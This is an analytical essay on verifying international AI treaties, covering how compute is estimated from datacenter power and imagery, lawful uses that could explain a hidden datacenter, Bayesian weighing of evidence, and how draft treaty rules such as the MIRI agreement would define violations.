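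Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft datacenter in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. For Colossus, the Federation's study gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts using Epoch AI's method, while the published figure is 300. A range that wide can distinguish a huge datacenter from a medium one, but it can't show whether a site is 20 percent over a limit.

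The second step requires knowing which chips the datacenter holds, and images of a finished building don't show them. Epoch AI usually infers the chips from the owner and the opening date. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft datacenter running by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia's B200 chips, because Microsoft was buying those at the time. This method would work much less well for a secret datacenter, because the verifier might not know who owned it, and a state that concealed the building would probably have concealed its chip purchases too.

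### What ten megawatts of chips could compute

Suppose that a verifier has found a datacenter drawing about 10 megawatts and estimates that it holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is a round figure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, which is 20 percent more power per chip. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, the site's speed is:

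10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

That comes to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, as in the earlier calculation for ten thousand H100s.

Whether that is a lot depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, datacenters of different sizes would reach those limits after the following times:

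| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| **10,000 (the example site)** | **3 days** | **29 days** | **8 years** |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the example site seems unlikely to be used on its own for a prohibited training run. The run would take eight years, and newer chips would finish it far sooner. Observers can therefore clear a datacenter based on its size, without going inside.

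Before clearing a site, however, the verifier should make generous assumptions about its computing power. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Assuming 8-bit training would halve every time in the table. The site might also hold better chips than the verifier supposed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that Google's Omaha datacenter will have about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2028. A 10-megawatt site with equally efficient chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 21 months using 8-bit arithmetic. It would still be an unlikely place for such a run, but 21 months leaves a much smaller margin than eight years.

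Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a training run at the same site could break the treaty in a month. That capacity makes the site worth investigating, but it is not evidence that a violation took place.

Even for the largest datacenters, computing capacity does not establish whether a site is training models. In November 2026 Epoch AI's catalog put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days. Huawei's datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and would need about a year. But Epoch AI defines its entries as places that may "experiment on, train, and deploy AI models", so a site's presence in the catalog does not indicate which of these it does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that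 distinguishing training from inference by power use would require, at a minimum, an on-site meter that samples twice a second or faster.

The table also shows that satellites are poorly suited to verifying the lowest proposed limit. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take about 80 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a shipping container. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 800, still well below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take roughly 80,000, in a datacenter of about 80 megawatts that would be hard to hide. A state that wanted to verify a treaty mainly with its own satellites would therefore have to accept a high limit, which would leave a great deal of AI development unrestricted.

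### Why power capacity can mislead

A large power supply may have nothing to do with AI. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some of them as large as 500 megawatts. The machines in such a mine typically do one fixed calculation and cannot train a model. Ordinary cloud servers, which store files and run websites, are a bigger source of confusion. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of datacenter electricity went to non-AI work. AI has grown quickly since, but the older datacenters are still there, and a verifier who converted their megawatts into H100-equivalents would overestimate how many AI chips they hold.

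Even at an AI datacenter, some of the power capacity may be for equipment that has not been installed yet. Khazna designed the Ajman site for twenty halls of 5 megawatts each, and a substation sized for all twenty would be little evidence of how many held chips. Finished datacenters also use less than their full capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The sites in Epoch AI's catalog typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average.

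Estimating computing capacity from power can also give too low a figure, mostly because some chips provide more computing per megawatt than others. The Anthropic-Amazon datacenter at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity in the catalog, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, but its chips give it over a third more computing capacity. Ten megawatts would support about 8,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, and about 12,000 at Colossus 2's. The ratio also changes at a single site when its owner installs newer hardware. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha datacenter's power will grow by two thirds by 2028, while its computing capacity will more than quadruple. Across the industry, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, so an estimate based on last year's chips would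 soon be too low.

An analyst who counts only visible cooling fans would also badly underestimate how many chips some datacenters hold. The standard Amazon datacenter has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### One training run at several sites

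The calculation for the example site assumed that the whole run took place there, but a developer can divide a run among several datacenters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest way to do this. At each step of training, every datacenter processes part of the data, and the sites combine their results before updating the weights. Google trained its early Gemini models this way.

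Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over twenty sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Nobody has shown that satellites can reliably find datacenters of that size. One site alone would take about 16 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. All twenty together could do it in ten months, or a little over a year if splitting the work required 30 percent more computing, an inefficiency that Scher and Thiergart think a determined state would accept. A verifier who judged each site separately by its size would correctly find each one too small for the training run, but would miss that the twenty together could complete it.

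Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* objects that linking many small sites in this way would take huge amounts of fiber-optic cable, and that laying it would mean construction projects that are easy to track. This is a good reason to doubt that a state could secretly build such a network from nothing, but it applies less to datacenters that already have fast connections. Researchers have also found ways to synchronize less often, which reduces the traffic. Transformer itself notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs fewer updates between chips and is therefore easier to spread across sites.

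Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should monitor datacenter construction but rely more on tracking AI chips from the factory, because fewer than twenty factories make them. With a reliable count, the verifier could apply the formula to a state's total, wherever the chips were.

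## Lawful uses that fit the same datacenter

An accurate count of a state's AI chips shows how much the state could compute, but many AI chips are never used for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

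A state whose undeclared datacenter is discovered could therefore say that the site serves customers, rents out chips, trains models below the treaty's limit, runs scientific simulations, or does classified work that the treaty does not forbid.

### Serving customers

Commercial inference needs AI chips with a lot of fast memory. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so an operator spreads each copy over a small group of chips with fast links between them, and adds groups as demand grows. Each group handles its own requests and exchanges little data with the others. A large training run needs fast links throughout the hall, so finding them only within small groups would support the view that the datacenter is used for inference. Finding them throughout the hall would be only slight evidence against that view, since an operator may want the option of switching between inference and training.

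Inspectors can seldom tell from the chips whether a datacenter is used for training or inference, because most chips can do both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, says in the *Summary* of its report by Scher and Thiergart that some newer chips, such as Groq's, specialize in inference and would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training. A hall full of these chips would be good evidence of inference, although MIRI warns that a determined state might still train on them.

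Operators often put inference close to users because distance delays each answer, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains. A remote site would be slightly odd for serving a chatbot, but not for running AI agents that work for hours before reporting back.

It would be stranger for a supposed customer service to exchange hardly any data with the outside world. However, text takes up very little room. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, a token being a fragment of text that takes about four bytes to store:

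10,000 chips × 1,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes = 40 megabytes per second

A good home fiber connection can carry that much traffic. Customers' questions, documents and images would add to it, perhaps many times over. Modest traffic would still be normal for a text service, but traffic close to zero would not.

A very large inference site would not be suspicious merely for its size. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

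### Renting out the chips

A cloud company needs the same AI chips, along with storage, ordinary processors and software that keeps customers' data separate. Much of the industry relies on cloud companies for computing. They own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Cloud rental only partly explains a datacenter, because it tells inspectors what the owner does but not what the customer is computing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first datacenter in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nothing about the building had to change for a different company to use its chips.

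One tenant can lawfully occupy a whole site, so a verifier should not expect many customers. But it would be odd for a rental business to have no prices or sales staff, or for its sole customer to exist only on paper.

### Training below the limit

Permitted training is the hardest explanation to test because it uses the same chips, links and software as prohibited training and differs only in total FLOP. The earlier example site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Twenty days of training there would total 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is permitted under a limit of 10^25. A prohibited run at the same site would look the same until it crossed the limit on the twenty-ninth day.

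The developer could also stop after twenty days, save the weights, and later resume training from them. Three such runs would total about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a treaty would have to specify whether they count as one run.

Much lawful training has little to do with chatbots. By outside estimates, Meta used roughly half of its AI compute in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as Instagram. Epoch AI describes these systems as large transformers, the same family of models that chatbots use. A verifier who recognized the software might still not know what the model was for.

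A verifier would have reason to question a site far larger than its stated projects need. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents claimed to train only models of 10^24 FLOP. Each training run would take about seven hours, and the verifier would want to know what the chips were used for during the rest of the year.

### Scientific simulation

Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions typically divide space into small cells and repeatedly calculate how each cell affects its neighbors. The chips exchange results constantly, so they need fast links throughout the data hall, as they would for a large training run.

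Many simulations use 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, whereas AI training works well with 16 bits or even 8. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. Nvidia's later B300 can perform little more than one trillion, because the company used the space on the chip for low-precision arithmetic instead. A datacenter full of B300s would therefore be poorly suited to traditional simulations.

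Finding chips suited to scientific simulation would not do much to clear the state, because a chip can be good at both simulation and training. The H100, for example, handles 64-bit arithmetic well enough for many simulations and also trains models well. Some scientists have also replaced traditional simulations with AI models, as in weather forecasting, and these models run well on low-precision chips such as the B300. An operator with B300s could say it uses them for this purpose, but it would then be admitting to some training.

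### Classified government work

A treaty that limited only large training runs would still allow most military and intelligence computing. Governments could use AI chips to analyze satellite images, simulate weapons or run models for their armed forces. This work does not need distinctive hardware or a distinctive layout, because it involves the same kinds of workload as civilian computing, under tighter security.

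A classified site might have guards, no customers and no connection to the public internet. A lack of outside traffic would undermine a claim of commercial inference, but it would be normal at a classified site. The inspected state could choose between these explanations after learning what the verifier had found. A claim of classified work would be less plausible if the site had a private owner with no government contracts, or staff without security clearances.

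Syria made a similar claim about al-Kibar, and photographs from inside the building refuted it. Photographs of racks of chips, however, would look the same whether the chips were used for classified work or a prohibited training run.

### Where training and inference overlap

Modern training includes a great deal of inference, although these explanations treat the two as separate activities. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of existing text. They then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the chips are doing inference while it generates these attempts. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch.

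Generation can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it took about 70, 85 and more than 90 percent of each training step. The paper's own test found 49 percent, rising to 58 percent with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses 70 percent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

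The range is wide because the share depends on the length of the answers, which can grow during training. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes a run in which the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. A verifier who visited early and late in the same run might see quite different proportions of generation and weight updates.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes an extreme case, a method that trains a small model to suggest ideas to another model, which must try them out many times so that software can score them. In a typical 413-second step, these attempts and their scoring took about 94 percent of the time, and updating the weights took about 10 seconds.

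A share of time is not the same as a share of FLOP, and a treaty could count either. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation into three parts:

total FLOP = generation + scoring + weight updates

By the usual estimate, a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token. Training on that token takes about 6N, because the software runs the model forward and then backward to calculate how each weight should change. If the developer trained once on every generated token, and scoring took almost no compute, weight updates would account for 6N of the 8N FLOP, or 75 percent. If the developer trained on only a quarter of the tokens, the updates' share would fall to 43 percent.

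The model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. During an update they can process many tokens at once, so generation takes up a larger share of the run's time than of its arithmetic. If updates account for 43 percent of the arithmetic, a treaty that ignored generation would count a reinforcement-learning run of 10^25 FLOP as only 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that counted generation would need a rule for distinguishing it from ordinary inference.

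Gholipour and colleagues point out that generating answers for training uses the same software engines as a commercial service, but the output returns to the training process, and the updated weights have to reach the generating chips before the next round. In the simplest systems, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is complete. Instruments inside the datacenter might detect this pattern. But the developer could generate the answers at one site and update the weights at another. The first site would then run only inference, yet it could supply most of the chip time for a prohibited run.

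Models can also produce training data without being part of such a loop. A developer might have a large model write millions of worked solutions in March, then train a different model on them at another datacenter in June. In March the first datacenter would be running a finished model, and the developer might not yet have decided how to use the output. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the March computation counts toward the June training run, and inspecting the chips would not settle it.

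Company accounts do not separate training from inference either. According to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated one third or less to serving customers. But research and development includes inference, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning and testing new models. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That category can also include both, because an AI agent doing research uses inference, while any experiment it starts may be training.

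Figures for the whole industry are less certain still. Brookings cites a 2026 International Energy Agency report as saying that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". McKinsey projects that inference will not overtake training until 2027, and the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI called the trend unclear in an August 2025 report. A verifier could not use these figures to reliably estimate the probability that a newly discovered datacenter is training anything.

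As Daley notes, more computing during inference can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run. A model that reasons for longer before answering can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Its ability to use the extra time well comes partly from earlier training, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls reasoning training. A state could finish a permitted training run and then gain much of what the treaty's drafters feared by using more chips for inference. This would be a good reason to extend the treaty, and Scher and Thiergart think future agreements may need to cover inference, but it would not make the datacenter unlawful under a limit on training.

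### What secrecy shows

Concealment does not settle whether a datacenter is being used for prohibited training. Classified work is perhaps the only lawful use that requires a hidden building, but other lawful operators have had a strong reason to protect their sites since March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenters in the Gulf. The strikes also interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the datacenter in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

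Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defenses among the possible responses. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites the owner of a Kansas bunker company, who said that underground construction in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. He expected it to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary datacenter.

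Jones found that few companies are going underground. Many are adding protection above ground, including blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers, and an operator can protect its data more cheaply by keeping copies in another region. A buried datacenter would therefore still be unusual, and a verifier could reasonably give that some weight, but fences and thick walls deserve almost none.

A datacenter buried to protect it from drones can also be declared to inspectors. An operator that fears an attack has good reason to keep the site's location from the public, but it could still tell the verifier, unless the state it fears takes part in the inspections, as it probably would under a treaty between rivals.

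A government might also hide a datacenter for reasons other than training. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle. A state that had smuggled thousands of them past export controls might conceal the datacenter to protect its suppliers, even if it used the chips only to answer customers' questions. The concealment would then be evidence of export-control violations rather than of training that the treaty forbids.

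### How much a discovery should change the verifier's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the innocent explanations matter. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the site carried out a prohibited training run, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it did not. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and none is an estimate of how often states cheat.

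Suppose the verifier starts with a 2 percent probability that a datacenter is being used for prohibited training. Out of 1,000 comparable datacenters, 20 would be used for it and 980 would not. The table shows how each of three kinds of evidence, on its own, would change the 2 percent probability.

| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Guilty sites that show it | Innocent sites that show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt afterward |
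|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity for a prohibited run | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Concealment | 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% |
| A design with almost no innocent use | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 67% |

In the second row, half of the 20 sites doing prohibited training are hidden (10 sites), as are 5 percent of the 980 lawful sites (49 sites). Only 10 of the 59 hidden sites, or 17 percent, are doing prohibited training. Sites doing prohibited training are ten times as likely to be hidden, but lawful sites are so numerous that they still make up most of the hidden ones.

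The reactor at al-Kibar belongs in the last row, with a high likelihood ratio, because its design had almost no civilian explanation. Many lawful operators need as much capacity as a prohibited run would, so finding a datacenter that large has a low likelihood ratio and belongs in the first row. The discovery could be just as dramatic, with secret images and an angry denial, and still change the probability of a prohibited run by only one percentage point.

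The starting probability also matters. If earlier intelligence had raised it to 20 percent, for example, the same three ratios would give probabilities of 27, 71 and 96 percent. American analysts had followed contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear specialists for years before they saw the photographs from al-Kibar, so they had reason to start well above 2 percent.

Attacks like those in the Gulf would lower the ratio for concealment by giving innocent operators a reason to hide their sites. If 20 percent of innocent operators hid their sites instead of 5 percent, and guilty operators behaved as before, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5, and the probability that a hidden datacenter is guilty would fall from 17 percent to 5 percent.

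If a verifier finds both capacity and concealment, multiplying their ratios gives 15 and a probability of 23 percent. This is correct only if larger sites are no more likely to be hidden than smaller ones within each group, guilty and innocent. Operators with more equipment to lose may well hide it more often. Concealment would then partly reflect the size of the site, and multiplying the ratios could count the same fact twice.

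Ruling out one innocent explanation can matter more than adding another suspicious detail. Suppose that 100 of the 980 innocent sites do classified work, and that 80 of those have almost no outside traffic. Suppose also that 22 of the other 880 innocent sites and 16 of the 20 guilty sites have almost no outside traffic. Of the 118 sites with almost no outside traffic, 16 are guilty, so such a site has a 14 percent probability of guilt. If the verifier could establish that the site was not doing classified work, 38 candidates would remain, and the probability would rise to 42 percent.

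## Treaty rules under which an undeclared datacenter is itself a violation

A verifier has to estimate the probability of a prohibited training run only if the treaty prohibits training runs. A treaty could instead prohibit undeclared large datacenters. Finding one would then come close to proving a violation, whatever its chips were computing. This is a sound objection to treating a discovery as weak evidence, and the most serious one.

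Published proposals contain four kinds of rule: a ban on training runs above a certain size, a requirement that states declare their runs, a requirement that states declare their chips or the sites that house them, and a ban on large groups of chips that inspectors do not monitor. One treaty can contain all four, and a datacenter can violate some without violating the others.

### Proposed limits

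The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers wrote as an example of a complete treaty. It contains all four kinds of rule and would create a coalition of states led by the United States and China. MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

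The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit a thousand times as high, 10^27 FLOP, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), but his limit covers all the computation behind any output of a model, including the inference that produced it. He would also limit how fast a model may compute during inference.

Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the same total for training in *A Narrow Path* (2025), according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. The table shows the main limits in these three texts.

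| Proposal | Prohibited above | Report or permission needed above | Limits on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP behind any output | 10^25 FLOP | For a model's speed: report above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^20 |
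| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^19 |

Koopmanschap and Barten also attribute a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposes halting training above some threshold, but it introduces 10^25 FLOP as a figure that other proposals often cite, and describes crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Under that description, a verifier who finds a run above 10^25 FLOP has not necessarily found a violation.

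Some proposals would reserve the largest training runs for an international institution. *Taking control* (2023) recommends prohibiting everyone else from training models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for a moratorium of this kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes a version by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

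### A ban on large training runs

To prove a breach of the MIRI draft's training ban, a verifier would have to show that:

- a computation adjusted a model's weights;
- it formed a single training run of more than 10^24 FLOP;
- it took place after the agreement took effect;
- the state carried it out or permitted it.

Finding a datacenter proves none of these. It shows at most that somebody in the state had the means.

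The draft does remove two possible arguments. An operator could not halve its compute total by calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because the draft uses whichever way of counting gives the higher figure. The verifier also would not have to prove what the model was for, because under the draft's definitions states would assume that any unauthorized training above the limits was aimed at creating superintelligence.

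The lower limit for existing models makes proof harder. The draft sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training after a model's first main stage. It also counts any training of a model that existed when the agreement took effect as post-training. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore need approval if the developer started with a new model, but would be prohibited outright if it started with one that predated the agreement. The chips could do much the same work in both cases, so the verifier would have to find out which model the developer started with.

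Checking compliance with Aguirre's limit would require even more information about past computation. According to the technical appendix on the Keep the Future Human website, the total includes inference, data preparation and training. If another model produced some of the data, the computation behind that model also counts, and so on back to a point where a human significantly changed the input. Much of that computation may have happened at other datacenters, so a complete record of one site's work might not be enough to establish the total.

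*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that only the consortium be allowed to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If a verifier found a secret datacenter, it could probably rule out the consortium as the owner, but it would still have to prove that such a run took place.

### A duty to declare training runs

The MIRI draft would require a state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. A verifier could easily tell whether a state had reported a run, but would still have to prove that a reportable run had started.

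A low reporting limit makes it much easier to prove that a training run was large enough to report. MIRI calculates that 10,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes. If a former employee proved that a site of this size spent a week training a model, the verifier would hardly need to measure the total compute to show that the run exceeded the limit. But a site used only to answer customers' questions or simulate the weather would have had nothing to report.

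Aguirre's proposed reporting duty starts at 10^25 FLOP, or at a computing speed that takes about 1,000 H100s. It covers running models as well as training them, so the operator of an inference site could break it. However, each country would impose the duty by law on those who train and run models there. A company that hid a model from its government would break that law, but the state might not have broken the treaty.

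### A duty to declare chips or sites

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA checks whether the information states declare is true and whether they left anything out. Under an AI treaty with similar checks, an undeclared datacenter would be evidence that a state's declaration was incomplete.

Article V of the MIRI draft would require each state to submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and the state would have to update it at least every 90 days. To prove a breach, the verifier would show that a cluster large enough to require registration was at a particular location and was missing from the register. The verifier would not have to show what the chips were used for, just as the IAEA's Board could find that Syria had failed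 to declare a reactor even though it never ran.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking individual chips instead of starting with buildings. A global registry would record chip production and sales, and custody records would show who holds the chips afterward. Finding a building would prove less under this system, because its owner might have recorded every chip correctly. The verifier would have to get inside, read serial numbers and compare them with the records. If the registry listed those chips in another country, the records would be false. The custody records would also include the chips' declared use, but proving that entry false would require evidence of the workload.

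### A ban on unmonitored chips

Article V also requires states to keep every covered chip cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, are joined by fast links, or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the drafters seem to accept the risk of leaving smaller groups unmonitored.

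Under this rule, a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitoring system is itself a violation, and the verifier would need to prove both its size and that it was unmonitored. Registering the cluster late would correct the omission, but the state would remain in breach until monitoring began. The draft also prohibits states from splitting up a cluster to escape the definition, and from moving unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

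Disguising a datacenter with camouflage like Syria's could also be a violation in itself, because states promise in Article X not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by satellites and other national means of surveillance. Under a treaty that only limited training, the camouflage would merely be suspicious.

States have previously written treaties around what they could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A ban on unmonitored chips follows similar reasoning because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can establish what the chips have computed.

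### The same hidden site under different rules

Suppose a state joined a treaty a year ago and has never declared one of its datacenters. An employee gives a foreign government photographs and delivery records, and analysts authenticate them. This evidence shows that the site has held 10,000 H100s for most of that year. No outsider knows what the chips have been computing.

| Rule | What the discovery establishes |
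|---|---|
| MIRI draft: no unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A breach |
| MIRI draft: register of clusters due within 120 days | A breach |
| MIRI draft: report training runs above 10^22 FLOP | A suspicion, since almost any serious training there would need a report |
| MIRI draft: no training above 10^24 FLOP | A suspicion, since the site could reach the limit in about 1.2 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*: no output with more than 10^27 FLOP behind it | Little, since the site would need about three years on its own |

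Both times assume that the chips train with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. Training with 16-bit numbers would take longer. The site could reach Aguirre's limit sooner if its work built on a very large model from elsewhere, but finding the building would not show that the work had used such a model.

The verifier could prove the first breach even if it had overestimated the number of chips by a factor of 600, because the site would still hold more than 16. But much smaller errors in the estimates of speed or running time could prevent it from proving that a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP took place.

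Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path* as prohibiting more than 10^19 FLOP per second. If that limit applies to a datacenter's capacity, whether the example site breaches it depends on which operations are counted. Its ten thousand H100s can perform about 9.9 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second, slightly under the limit, or about twice as many 8-bit operations, well over it, so the treaty would have to specify which to count. If the limit applies to a model's speed, as Aguirre's does, the site's capacity would not prove a breach under either count.

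### What a declaration rule leaves to prove

Even to enforce a ban on unmonitored chips, a verifier must know what kind of chips are in the building. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, adds that the term may include others that operators could effectively repurpose, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. A verifier who knew only that a site drew 10 megawatts could not tell whether it was an AI datacenter or a cryptocurrency mine. The photographs and delivery records in the example matter mainly because they rule out a cryptocurrency mine.

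Small differences in wording can also change which clusters a treaty covers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles the MIRI draft and has the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but it counts only computing capacity. The MIRI draft also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Ten chips as fast as an H100 but with twice its memory would have 1,600 gigabytes in total, so only the MIRI draft would cover them.

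The verifier must also show that the registration deadline had passed. Article V gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but an appendix to the same draft requires them to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year. On day 200, a state with an unregistered cluster of 50 chips would have missed the deadline in Article V but would be on time under the appendix. An unregistered cluster of 10,000 chips would be late under both. Negotiators would need to remove this contradiction before anyone relied on the text to prove a breach.

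A treaty could require a declaration when construction starts, when the chips arrive or when the site begins operating. The MIRI draft ties the duty to the chips. An empty hall with a large substation would therefore not violate Article V. The verifier would have to prove that a covered cluster was inside, but not that anyone had switched the chips on. Even broken chips count until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction. The state could not easily excuse a missing declaration by saying the chips had just arrived, because it would have to give notice at least 14 days before moving AI chips and wait for approval.

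The state must also be bound by the rule. A country that never joined the treaty would not breach it by keeping a datacenter secret. A state that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement. The drafters suggest one similar to its nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

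A treaty's legal status matters when one country accuses another of violating it, as a Cold War dispute shows. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty before either country had ratified it, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The two sides later resolved the concerns.

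Article V would require each state to register the clusters within its jurisdiction, including those that belong to foreign companies. The verifier could therefore show that the host state's register was incomplete without finding out who was renting the chips.

### The costs of making possession the offense

A ban on unmonitored chips makes violations easier to prove because it covers much more than dangerous training. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit of 16, and a university department or a small company could own that many. MIRI expects sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The rule would therefore apply to many sites that inspectors would struggle to find.

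Owners who complied would bear much of the burden. They would have to register their chips, admit monitors and get approval before moving equipment. Many small clusters would have to move to shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this overly onerous because cloud customers already work that way. But some owners keep their own computers so that sensitive data stays in the building, and the rule would take that choice away.

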